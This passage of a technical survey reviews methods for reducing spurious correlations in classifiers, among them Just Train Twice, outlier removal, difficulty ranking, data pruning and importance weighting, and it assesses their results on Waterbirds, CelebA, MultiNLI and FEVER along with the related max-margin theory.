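If some errors are unlearnable, one remedy is to remove them before the second round of training. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2022) tried this on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a dataset in which the model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Negation words are the spurious attribute in both datasets, and 86% of the FEVER claims that contain one are labelled "refuted".

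Their method looks at the features x that the network computes just before its final layer. For each example it calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the average of its class,

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the class and Σ its covariance matrix. This distance takes into account that features vary more in some directions than in others. Misclassified examples that are unusually far from their class mean lose their extra weight, but they stay in the training data once. The method removed 2,077 examples from the error set on FEVER and 1,821 on MultiNLI.

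| Training | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.8% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.8% | 50.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| With outliers removed | 87.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% | 77.3% |

Over five runs, two of the differences from ordinary Just Train Twice were statistically significant: gains of 0.6 points in average accuracy on FEVER and 1.8 points in worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. Chen and colleagues then checked 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset by hand. On FEVER, 24 of the outliers and one of the other examples had the wrong label. On MultiNLI, 10 of the outliers and 4 of the other examples did. One FEVER claim, for example, dates the song "Nice & Slow" to 1968 and is labeled "supported", although the date in the evidence is 1998.

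Distance from the class mean therefore finds some wrong labels, but most of the outliers were labeled correctly. This is a risk for the method because the aligned majority largely determines the class mean, so a conflicting example may be far from it for that reason alone. On FEVER, nearly all the outliers were supported claims, and on MultiNLI, nearly all were entailed sentences. FEVER's worst group is the supported claims that contain a negation word, and its accuracy did not improve. The worst group on MultiNLI lost almost none of its examples, so its gain must have come indirectly, perhaps from a cleaner boundary between the classes.

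### Ranking examples instead of dividing them

An error set divides the training data in two, but examples can contain more than one spurious cue. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) ranks the examples of each class by how many such cues they contain, on the assumption that examples with fewer cues are harder to learn. In the paper's loss curves, the model learns examples with a spurious cue much faster than examples without one. Earlier theoretical work cited in *Sebra* shows that discovering spurious attributes requires either assumptions or additional information about the data.

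Kappiyath and colleagues test mainly on UrbanCars, a synthetic dataset of city cars and country cars. The background usually matches the type of car, and so does a second object, such as a fire hydrant or an animal. A model trained in the ordinary way learns the background first, then learns the second object and the car at about the same time. The order in which it learns the examples is therefore a poor guide to how many cues they contain. That order had a Kendall's τ of only 0.12 with the true order, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated.

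To separate the stages, their method removes each example from training once the network gives its correct label a probability p above a threshold. When the pictures it can classify by background are gone, the network has to learn the next easiest cue, and so on until only the car is left. The method ranks examples by the epoch in which it removes them. This raised τ to 0.79. Weighting the remaining examples by p^(1/β), where β is a constant, makes the network finish learning the easy ones before the harder ones, and raised τ to 0.85.

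With two spurious attributes, the errors of a single first model helped little. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with Just Train Twice and 33.2% with ERM. *Sebra* reached 73.8%, close to the 75.7% of group DRO, which needs labels for both attributes. On a version of CelebA where the task is to recognise a smile and the spurious attributes are age and gender, Just Train Twice reached 38.7%, ERM 36.0% and *Sebra* 65.3%. Part of *Sebra*'s advantage may come from its second stage, in which Kappiyath and colleagues train the network to give similar representations to examples of the same class with different ranks, instead of using the ranking to weight the loss. On MultiNLI, which has one spurious attribute, *Sebra* led Just Train Twice by only 72.3% to 69.1%.

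Wrong labels are also a problem for a ranking by difficulty. A mislabeled picture is hard to learn whatever its background, so it tends to rank among the examples that seem least spurious.

### Blurring the pictures

All these methods depend on what a network learns early. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead starts from a network that has finished training and now classifies most of its training pictures correctly. He blurs each picture and flags it if the prediction changes. He argues that the network classifies aligned examples by a shared rule, which survives the blur, but has memorized conflicting ones by details that the blur removes.

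On Waterbirds, this flagged 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. This does not prove that memorization is the cause, because the blur removes fine detail but preserves coarse colour, so it damages the bird more than the background. Any network that uses both would tend to change its prediction when the two indicate different classes. The blur might also fail to detect a spurious attribute that consists of fine detail, such as the metal token in the chest X-rays.

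Kumar then trained a new network, giving flagged landbirds, other landbirds, flagged waterbirds and other waterbirds each a quarter of the total weight during training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he balanced the four true groups. These figures come from one dataset and a single run.

Of the 462 flagged pictures, only 169 were conflicting, a precision of 36.6%. Kumar argues that recall matters more, because a missed conflicting example keeps its low weight, whereas extra weight on an aligned example does little harm. Missed examples do matter when there are only 56 waterbirds on land to learn from. But under his weighting scheme, false alarms also take weight away from the conflicting examples, because all flagged examples share a fixed quarter of the weight.

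| Flagged pictures | Waterbirds among weighted pictures on land | Waterbirds among weighted pictures on water |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar's actual result | 24% | 81% |
| All conflicting pictures, same false alarms | 28% | 77% |
| Same conflicting pictures, no false alarms | 51% | 49% |

By this calculation, perfect precision would remove the link between background and bird, while perfect recall would barely weaken it. The test accuracies are consistent with this. Only 34% of the flagged landbirds were conflicting, compared with 51% of the flagged waterbirds, and the procedure helped landbirds on water much less than waterbirds on land. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% with the true groups, whereas accuracy on waterbirds on land rose by most of the possible gain.

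False alarms do less harm in Just Train Twice on Waterbirds because most come from the rarer class, which needs extra weight anyway, and because the upweight factor can be adjusted to compensate. Kumar's false alarms were mostly landbirds on land, the group that already had the most weight.

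## Correlations that are weak, rare or learned from few examples

In Waterbirds, 95% of the pictures in each class have the usual background, so a first model that relies on the background misclassifies most of the waterbirds on land. A spurious attribute can also mislead a network when only a minority of a class has it, but the first model's errors are then much less useful for identifying which examples to upweight.

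Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, built such a case from the CelebA photographs. The task is to tell men from women, and the spurious attribute is eyeglasses, which 10% of the men and none of the women in the training set wear. If no one in the training set wears eyeglasses, the network classifies women with eyeglasses well at test time. Adding a few men with eyeglasses to the training set considerably lowers its accuracy on these women.

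An early, heavily regularized model, like the one Just Train Twice uses to find its error set, did not separate men with eyeglasses from men without, even when half of the men wore them. This is probably because the network has to recognise most men without help from eyeglasses, so it learns something about faces early on that works for both groups.

The task also lacks overlap, because everyone with eyeglasses in the training set is a man. Reweighting cannot change this, and a first model cannot find women with eyeglasses for the second to learn from. Weights can still reduce the influence of the examples of men with eyeglasses, if necessary to zero, which is equivalent to deleting them. Mulchandani and Kim propose deleting only some of these examples, because they found that only a few cause the problem.

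### The same line on easy and hard pictures

To find out which examples teach a network a spurious correlation, Mulchandani and Kim used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They first trained a network on the original pictures for ten epochs and gave each picture the difficulty score

‖p − y‖₂,

where p lists the probabilities that the network assigns to the ten classes, and y has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. If the network gives the correct class 90% and one other class 10%, the score is 0.14. With the two probabilities exchanged, it is 1.27. For the cross-entropy loss, p − y is also the gradient with respect to the network's raw outputs, so a picture with a high score has more influence on the next update.

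They then drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 pictures of one class and trained a new network. These pictures make up 2% of their class and 0.2% of the training set. At test time, they drew the line on every picture of a second class and measured how many of them the network assigned to the first class.

When the line was on the 100 easiest pictures, the network made almost none of these mistakes, even if the artificial feature was larger. When it was on the 100 hardest, the network misclassified nearly the whole second class. Mulchandani and Kim also placed the line on sets of 100 pictures of intermediate difficulty. The network's reliance on the line grew more than proportionally with difficulty, so the hardest pictures had by far the largest effect.

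When the line was on easy pictures, the network learned to use it in the first few epochs but later stopped. When the line was on hard pictures, the network's reliance on it stayed the same or increased in the second half of training. A first model whose training stops early, like the identification model of Just Train Twice, may therefore rely on an attribute that a fully trained network would ignore.

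The contrast was just as clear in text. Mulchandani and Kim removed all pairs with negation words from MultiNLI, which left 191,504 pairs, and added "never" to the end of 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. They also added it to pairs in the test set with the other two labels.

| Contradictions with an added "never" in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| The 100 easiest | 55.2% |
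| The 100 hardest | 1.0% |

Mulchandani and Kim conclude that easy examples do not contribute to spurious correlations. That fits the image results, but here the easy examples lowered the score by 12 points. The absolute figures also need some caution, because adding "never" to a sentence can change whether it follows from the premise. But all three networks had the same kind of test, so this can't explain the gap between 55.2% and 1.0%.

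This experiment does not distinguish "hard" examples whose core feature is difficult to see from those whose core feature points to another class because the label is wrong or doubtful. The hardest 100 of the 57,498 contradictions could include many with wrong or doubtful labels. When a pair looks like an entailment but is labelled "contradiction", the word "never" is the only evidence for the label, so training strongly pushes the network to use it.

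### A handful of marked examples

Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, had already asked how few examples are enough for a network to learn a spurious correlation. They used CIFAR-10 and two sets of 60,000 training pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (items of clothing). In each, they added a pattern to 3, 5, 10, 20 or 100 randomly chosen pictures of one class, and also to larger sets of up to 500 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for the other two. The patterns were small shapes, random noise over the whole picture and, for MNIST, a shape resembling the digit one.

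Their spurious score is the share of test pictures for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the marked class by more than 0.1. This is a weaker effect than Mulchandani and Kim measured, because the probability can rise by that much without changing the predicted class. With the strongest noise pattern, three marked pictures raised the score significantly on all three datasets. A later version of the paper reports that even one can have a significant effect. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem.

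Faint patterns needed more examples to affect the networks. Small shapes had little effect on the convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 when fewer than 100 pictures contained them. Across the seven patterns, the average spurious score correlated strongly with how much the pattern changed the picture (between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the dataset). Yang and Chaudhuri conclude that networks learn conspicuous patterns more easily. But strong noise also obscures the object, which makes the core feature harder to use in those pictures. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding that hard examples matter most, although they did not measure difficulty.

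Natural attributes of photographs had similar effects. When the attribute was dim light or a grassy setting, 100 examples, less than 0.2% of the training data, were enough to have an effect in every case tested. With dim light, 10 examples affected two of three classes.

A simple model suggests why the core feature matters. Yang and Chaudhuri analysed linear regression with two classes, labeled −1 and +1, where a share γ of one class carries the pattern. Let s be the squared strength of the pattern and c that of the core feature, with noise variances σ_s² and σ_c², and let κ be the penalty on large parameters. For small γ, solving their equations gives the amount by which the pattern shifts the prediction:

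shift ≈ (γ/2) · s / (σ_s² + κ) · (σ_c² + κ) / (σ_c² + κ + c).

The published formula has s in place of c at the end, apparently by mistake. The last factor is close to zero when the core feature separates the classes cleanly, and close to one when noise hides it. Without a penalty, the factor is 0.1 if c is nine times the noise variance and 0.5 if the two are equal, so the same few marked examples have five times the effect in the second case. The formula describes how clear the core feature is in the whole dataset, whereas Mulchandani and Kim varied which examples had the line. Yang and Chaudhuri do not claim that the formula applies to neural networks, but their experiments agree with it in one respect, since stronger penalties on large parameters reduced the spurious score.

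#### Deleting the examples after training

Yang and Chaudhuri trained networks with 3 to 100 pictures that carried the strongest noise pattern, then tried to remove the effect by deleting those pictures. They tested two standard methods that avoid training a new network. The first continues training on the remaining data, which they did for another 70 epochs, as long as the original training. The second uses influence functions, which estimate how the parameters would have differed without the deleted pictures. After either method, the spurious scores were about the same as before.

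Continued training probably fails because none of the remaining pictures contains the pattern, so the network's response to it no longer affects the loss and training does little to change it. A new network trained without the marked pictures would never be exposed to the pattern. For rare attributes, it may therefore matter that Just Train Twice trains its final model from scratch instead of continuing with the first one.

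### Removing the hardest examples

Mulchandani and Kim remove examples before training. Their first test, on the eyeglasses task, removed only men with eyeglasses. Removing the 10% of these men with the highest difficulty scores significantly improved accuracy on women with eyeglasses, while removing the easiest 97% did not. They describe the hardest 10% as 1% of the training set, but their appendix lists 2,500 men with eyeglasses, 2,500 men without and 5,000 women without, which would make it 2.5%. By the same counts, removing the easiest 97% would have left 75 men with eyeglasses, still enough to sustain the correlation.

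This test requires knowing who wears eyeglasses. The method itself does not, if the attribute is weak:

1. Train a network for a few epochs (ten for the eyeglasses task) and compute the difficulty score of every training example.
2. Remove the same proportion of the hardest examples from each class.
3. Train a new network on the rest by ERM.

The method works without attribute labels because a weak attribute has little effect on difficulty. Men with eyeglasses are spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest quarter of the training data, so removing the hardest examples of each class also removes the men with eyeglasses who do the most damage. Mulchandani and Kim tried removing between 10% and 97% of the data and found that removing a small fraction was enough to raise worst-group accuracy.

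They found the same on Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs in 15 classes where snow and trees, for example, accompany both skis and dog sleds. Their training set had 100 pictures of skis but only 59 of dog sleds, chosen to show little of this scenery. Removing the hardest 4% to 20% of the data reduced the number of dog sleds that the network misclassified as skis, but removing the easiest examples did not.

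This procedure would do damage on the standard benchmarks. The hardest pictures in Waterbirds are mostly those with the unusual background, which Just Train Twice repeats. Mulchandani and Kim therefore use group labels on these benchmarks and remove the hardest examples only from groups in which the attribute accompanies its usual label. They report good results when removing 25% to 75% on Waterbirds and 20% to 33% on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

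| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.8% (98.1%) | 65.9% (82.8%) |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% (93.3%) | 72.6% (78.6%) |
| Group DRO (uses training group labels) | 86.0% (93.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| Removing hard examples (uses training group labels) | 90.9% (92.5%) | 75.9% (81.1%) |

Mulchandani and Kim overstate these results by calling them state of the art. Group DRO does better on MultiNLI, and would also do slightly better on Waterbirds, going by the 91.4% that Liu and colleagues quote for it. The comparison with Just Train Twice is also uneven, because Just Train Twice does not use the training group labels.

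It is unclear how much of the gain on Waterbirds comes from removing hard pictures, because Mulchandani and Kim also remove pictures until both classes are the same size. If, for example, they removed a quarter of the waterbirds on water, 849 waterbirds would remain. Matching this number by removing only landbirds on land would cut those from 3,498 to 665 and shrink the whole training set to about a third of its size. Removing the same number at random would also make the groups more equal, but they do not report that comparison. They do report a control on MultiNLI, where removing hard examples with the attribute improved worst-group accuracy but removing easy ones did not.

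Removing hard examples can also do harm that average accuracy does not show. Some examples are hard because they are mislabeled, but others show unusual people or objects that the network has few other chances to learn about. Overall test accuracy did not drop much in the eyeglasses task, but errors on a small group of unusual faces would barely affect it.

### Whether extra weight on hard examples can do harm

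In the eyeglasses task, the people whom Just Train Twice would repeat could be largely the same ones whom Mulchandani and Kim delete.

Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 men in the training set wear eyeglasses, and that the error set contains the hardest tenth of the men, regardless of eyeglasses. The error set then has 500 men, 50 of them with eyeglasses. With the upweight factor of 50 that Liu and colleagues used on CelebA, men with eyeglasses still make up 10% of the men's total weight. But the hardest 50 now carry 85% of the weight of the men with eyeglasses, up from 10%. If the network learns the correlation mainly from these 50 men, the second round of training could strengthen it.

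This is only a prediction. Mulchandani and Kim compared their method with Just Train Twice only on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, using the published figures, and did not run Just Train Twice on the eyeglasses task or on CIFAR-10 with the added line. Yang and Chaudhuri did not test it either. The opposite outcome is also possible, because the 450 hard men without eyeglasses get the same extra weight. The network can recognise them only by their faces, and learning to do so might make eyeglasses less useful.

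The closest available evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, and worst-group accuracy fell. According to Mulchandani and Kim's account, repeating these images should teach the network to rely on water, because they are hard examples that contain the attribute. Any such harm was smaller than the benefit of having more waterbirds. The question remains open for the eyeglasses task, where the classes are equally large and giving extra weight to hard examples of men brings no such benefit.

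#### When each account holds

If the spurious attribute is strong, examples are hard mainly because they lack the usual attribute, and a first model's errors can identify them. If it is weak, examples are hard mainly because of the core feature.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for the first case. Let α be the share of aligned examples in the training data, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious attribute and the core feature. If

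β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c,

then there is a period early in training when the expected loss is below log 2 for every aligned example and above it for every conflicting one. Since log 2 is the loss of a coin toss between two classes, the model would on average be right on exactly the aligned examples, which is the ideal case for Just Train Twice.

In Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the background has to be only 1.1 times as strong as the bird. In the eyeglasses task with equally many men and women, one can count men with eyeglasses and women without as aligned. If 10% of the men wear eyeglasses, α is 0.55 and eyeglasses would have to be ten times as strong as the face. If half of the men wear them, α is 0.75 and eyeglasses would have to be twice as strong. The comparison is rough because the theorem assumes that aligned examples are the majority in each class. The theorem also covers a simplified model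 of very wide networks, and it does not prove that the losses fail to separate when the condition is not met.

Other theory concentrates on strong correlations. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task where the core feature is a combination of inputs and the spurious attribute is simpler. It proves that the spurious attribute eventually dominates if the correlation is as strong as possible. The paper also notes that Just Train Twice assumes networks learn spurious attributes faster than core features, which has no general theoretical justification.

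Fazla and Hashemi try to measure the two kinds of difficulty separately, without group labels. They train a first network that increasingly favours the examples that are already easy for it, so that it learns mainly the attribute. They then add the logarithm of its probabilities to the outputs of a second network during training, so that the second network learns what the first cannot predict. An example's accumulated losses in the two networks are its two difficulty scores. Training with ERM on a tenth of the Waterbirds training set, chosen with these scores, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over ordinary training. But the first network can isolate the attribute only if the attribute is easier to learn than the core feature, so the method may fail on the eyeglasses task for the same reason as Just Train Twice.

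Someone with a new dataset therefore has to know which case applies before deciding whether to repeat the hard examples or delete them. Mulchandani and Kim determine this by sorting the training data by difficulty and checking where the examples with the attribute fall, which requires attribute labels for at least a sample. A dataset may also fall between the two cases. In MultiNLI, almost half of the examples with the attribute are in the easiest quarter of the data, but 15% are in the hardest quarter, where a method that repeats errors could still select them. A validation set that included women with eyeglasses would allow a direct comparison of the two methods, but somebody would have to suspect that eyeglasses were a problem before collecting one.

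## Whether a large network responds to example weights

Extra weight on the right examples helps only if it changes what the network learns. A small model can't fit all its training data, so the weights influence which examples it gets wrong. An overparameterized network can fit every training example, which leaves no training errors to shift from one group to another.

### How the effect of weights fades

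Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of each. In each run they gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other, and they recorded the share of test pictures that the network classified as dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected this share. This effect then shrank, and after 1,000 epochs the share had no clear relation to the weights.

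The networks' predictions for individual pictures also converged. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models gave a test picture the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same example weights but different random starting points. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which reduces some of the randomness, but there is no sign that the example weights caused extra disagreement. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change this result, because the network could still fit all of them.

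The effect of example weights can take a long time to disappear. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning, the share of pairs classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights, while training for such a task usually lasts three or four.

L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, preserved part of the effect of example weights, but dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step, did not. The effect also lasted through 1,000 epochs in a residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network. When Byrd and Lipton removed the normalization, the effect did not last that long, and they do not know why.

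Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, with three runs per setting and weight ratios up to 128:1. By about epoch 230, the networks classified half of the cat and dog test pictures as dogs, whatever the weights. L2 regularization again preserved some of the weights' effect, and dropout did not. But when one class had up to 16 times as many training pictures as the other, weighting failed to correct the imbalance even with L2 regularization. Vo tried only one regularization strength, so a stronger one might have worked.

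These experiments weighted whole classes, and none involved a spurious attribute. Vo came closer in a test that combined cats and dogs into "animal" and cars and trucks into "vehicle", then weighted the original categories within each class. All the networks had a validation accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing, so the test can't show whether the weights helped.

### Why the weights lose their effect

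A two-class classifier gives each example a score m in favour of its correct label, and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). This loss falls as m rises but never reaches zero. Once every score is positive, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by making the parameters larger, which raises all the scores.

For large m the loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight w turns this into

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

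Giving an example 100 times the weight is like lowering its score by log 100 ≈ 4.6. That matters a lot when scores are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500. When scores are that large, the examples with the lowest scores dominate the loss whatever their weights, so training mainly raises the lowest score relative to the size of the parameters.

A linear classifier ends up as the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. The boundary's position depends on where the examples are, and their weights don't matter as long as every weight is positive.

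A small example with two features shows how slowly this happens. The first feature is the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and the second is the background (+1 for water, −1 for land), so the four groups are the corners of a square. A linear classifier has a coefficient θ₁ for the bird and θ₂ for the background. Its score for the correct label is θ₁ + θ₂ on aligned examples and θ₁ − θ₂ on conflicting ones.

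Suppose the aligned examples carry a share v of the total weight, and training starts from zero and proceeds in very small steps. To keep the algebra simple, let the loss be exactly e^(−m). After training time t, the two scores are

log(1 + 2vt) on aligned examples and log(1 + 2(1 − v)t) on conflicting ones.

The table gives θ₂/θ₁, the influence of the background relative to that of the bird.

| Training time t | 95% of the weight on aligned examples | 50% | 5% |
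|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.62 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0 | −0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |

Both scores grow without limit, but they never differ by more than log 19 ≈ 2.9. Equal weights remove the background's influence from the start, but every choice of weights eventually leads to the same boundary, which depends only on the bird.

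### What is proved, and for which models

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent with equal weights leads to the max-margin classifier. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extend this to any weights between 1/M and M. Their result applies to linear classifiers trained with a small constant learning rate on data that a linear classifier can separate. After t steps, the classifier's direction differs from the max-margin direction by at most a constant times

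(log n + KL(p*, w) + M) / (γ · log t).

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the distance from the max-margin boundary to the nearest example, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distribution p* describes how much each example contributes to determining that boundary, and is zero for examples far from it. Weights that resemble p* make the classifier converge to the boundary faster, but do not move it.

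If a linear classifier can't separate all the data, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that depends on the inseparable examples. Vo tested this on points in two interlocking half-moons, which a straight line can't separate. The logistic regression boundary still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. A small neural network separated the points completely, and its boundary didn't depend on the weights by then.

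For neural networks, Xu and colleagues prove a weaker result. It covers networks that have no bias terms, use activation functions such as ReLU, and at some point separate the training data. For any bounded example weights, the network's margin relative to the size of its parameters approaches the largest possible value as the penalty on large parameters goes to zero. Two networks with the same margin can still disagree about new pictures, so this does not prove that example weights have no lasting effect on predictions.

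#### Weights that change during training

Group DRO updates its weights at every step, so results about fixed weights do not apply to it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers weights that change during training. Its simplest theorem is about linear regression with squared error, more parameters than examples, and linearly independent inputs (no input is a weighted sum of the others). Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of every training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the multiples. Exactly one combination of inputs, added to the initial parameters, fits all the labels, so if the training error goes to zero, the model converges to that solution whatever the weights were.

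Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared error, a small learning rate and weights that settle at positive values. As the width increases, the difference between the weighted network's predictions and those of a network trained by ERM from the same initialization goes to zero at any test point of bounded size. The proof relies on the parameters changing so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. They acknowledge that the result may not carry over to ordinary networks, whose features change more during training. With the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, so the same proof fails and the theorem for wide networks requires regularization.

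Regularization makes a difference only if it is strong enough to prevent a close fit to the training data. With squared error, if the training loss still falls below a small ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most order √ε. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With a penalty of 0.1, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters. With a penalty of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three solutions differed.

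The title of Zhai and colleagues' paper is broader than its theorems, which describe the end of very long training. Liu and colleagues measured large gains from reweighting, but they stopped training at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Zhai and colleagues list the absence of early stopping as a limitation of their work.

### When fitting every example favours the background

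In the example with two features, the max-margin classifier used only the bird, because nothing else could separate all four groups. A large network can instead use the background and memorize the exceptions. In their study of overparameterization, Sagawa and colleagues asked when training leads to this solution. They weighted each example by one over its group's share of the training data, so every group had the same total weight. On CelebA they trained a ten-layer residual network and varied its width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they used logistic regression on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. They report errors, so lower figures are better.

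| Dataset | Model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | wide networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | models that fit all the training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error, by contrast, was lower for the larger models. Without weights, worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. The weights therefore reduced worst-group error a great deal in the small models but little or not at all in the large ones.

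#### Two properties of the data

To find the cause, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 artificial examples, each with 100 noisy coordinates for the core feature and 100 for the spurious attribute. In the standard setting, 90% of the examples were aligned, and the noise in the core coordinates had 100 times the variance of the noise in the spurious ones. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious coordinates with pure noise, large models did best.

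Larger models did worse only when aligned examples were a large majority and the spurious attribute was informative enough relative to the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better than all the small ones. With 90% aligned examples, small models did better than large ones only if the spurious coordinates were no noisier than the core ones.

#### The cost of memorizing

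A simpler linear model makes the reason precise. The label y and the spurious attribute a are each +1 or −1, and the input has three parts:

- a core feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and variance σ_core²
- a spurious feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean a and variance σ_spu²
- N noise features with mean zero and variance σ_noise²/N each, unrelated to y and a.

When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. A classifier can then memorize an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its parameters, which corrects the example's score and barely affects the other scores.

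Each memorized example makes the parameter vector longer. The max-margin classifier has the same direction as the shortest parameter vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1, so it tends to memorize as few examples as possible. If σ_spu is small, a classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorize only the conflicting examples, and its squared length can be as low as

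constant + constant · n_conflicting / σ_noise².

A classifier that uses only the core feature has to memorize every example whose core feature is misleading or too weak, in all groups, so its squared length is at least

constant · n / σ_noise².

Suppose there are 5,000 examples, 250 of them conflicting, and σ_core = 1. The core feature then has the wrong sign in 16% of examples. A network that uses the spurious feature has to memorize 250 examples, fewer than the nearly 800 it would have to memorize if it used the core feature. Weighting does not change these counts, because an example with 19 times the weight still needs to be memorized only once.

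Theorem 1 of the paper turns the argument into a guarantee. It requires at least 100 conflicting examples that make up at most one in 2,001 of the total, σ_core² of at least 1, and very little noise in the spurious feature:

σ_spu² ≤ 1 / (16 · log(100 · n_aligned)).

σ_noise² also has an upper limit. Under these conditions, if N is large enough, the max-margin classifier, with or without weights, has a worst-group error of at least two thirds with high probability. Without noise features, the weighted classifier has a worst-group error below one quarter, at least when data is unlimited, σ_core² = 1 and the spurious feature is noiseless.

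These conditions are far more extreme than those in the benchmarks. They imply at least 200,100 examples, whereas in Waterbirds 5% of examples conflict with the spurious correlation. The theorem proves that increasing a network's size can do harm, but the evidence that it does so on ordinary datasets comes from the experiments. The theoretical model also assumes that the network relies on the spurious feature because it is less noisy. Sagawa and colleagues note that a network might instead rely on it because the core feature requires a more complicated rule, a case their theory does not cover.

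### Deleting examples instead of weighting them

Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, aiming for the same balanced distribution as weighting does. In CelebA this leaves 1,387 pictures per group, in total 3.4% of the training data. Large networks trained on these pictures had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best weighted network, which was also the narrowest, was trained on all the data and had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger networks did better both on the worst group and on average.

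This is because subsampling changes how many examples a classifier has to memorize. In the 5,000-example case, it would leave 250 conflicting and 250 aligned examples. A classifier that uses the spurious feature would still have to memorize 250, but one that uses the core feature would now have to memorize only about 80. Deleting an example gives it a weight of zero, the one value that the max-margin classifier results exclude.

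Repeating examples, as in Just Train Twice, does not have this advantage because a copy lies at the same point as the original and so leaves the max-margin boundary unchanged.

#### Extreme examples

Deleting examples can also help for reasons other than memorization. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, start from the fact that the max-margin boundary depends only on the outermost examples of each class. A larger sample usually contains more extreme examples, so the larger class extends further towards the boundary and pushes it into the smaller class.

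Suppose two classes have a single feature, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around −4 in the first class and +4 in the second, and the sample contains 10,000 examples of the first and 100 of the second. On average, the example nearest the other class lies 3.85 above the mean in the first class and 2.51 below it in the second, so the boundary halfway between them is at about 0.67 instead of 0. The small class has an error rate of about 0.04% with this boundary, compared with 0.003% for a boundary at 0. If each class were instead uniformly distributed over an interval of length 1, the outermost examples would lie very near the ends of the intervals, and the boundary would move by only about 0.005.

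With imbalanced groups, the direction of the boundary changes. Let ψ be the distance by which the spurious attribute shifts the features. If the most extreme aligned example lies somewhat more than 2ψ further out than the most extreme conflicting one, the max-margin classifier relies partly on the spurious attribute, and subsampling gives a lower worst-group error. If this difference becomes negligible compared with 2ψ as the sample size grows, the classifier ends up using only the core feature, even without subsampling.

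The abstract attributes the effect to heavy tails, but the theorems do not cover heavy-tailed distributions in the technical sense. They compare distributions such as the normal, whose extreme values keep growing as the sample grows, with bounded ones such as the uniform. Reliance on the spurious attribute is also moderate in the worked case with normal distributions, where the conditions keep the attribute's coefficient below about 41% of the core feature's.

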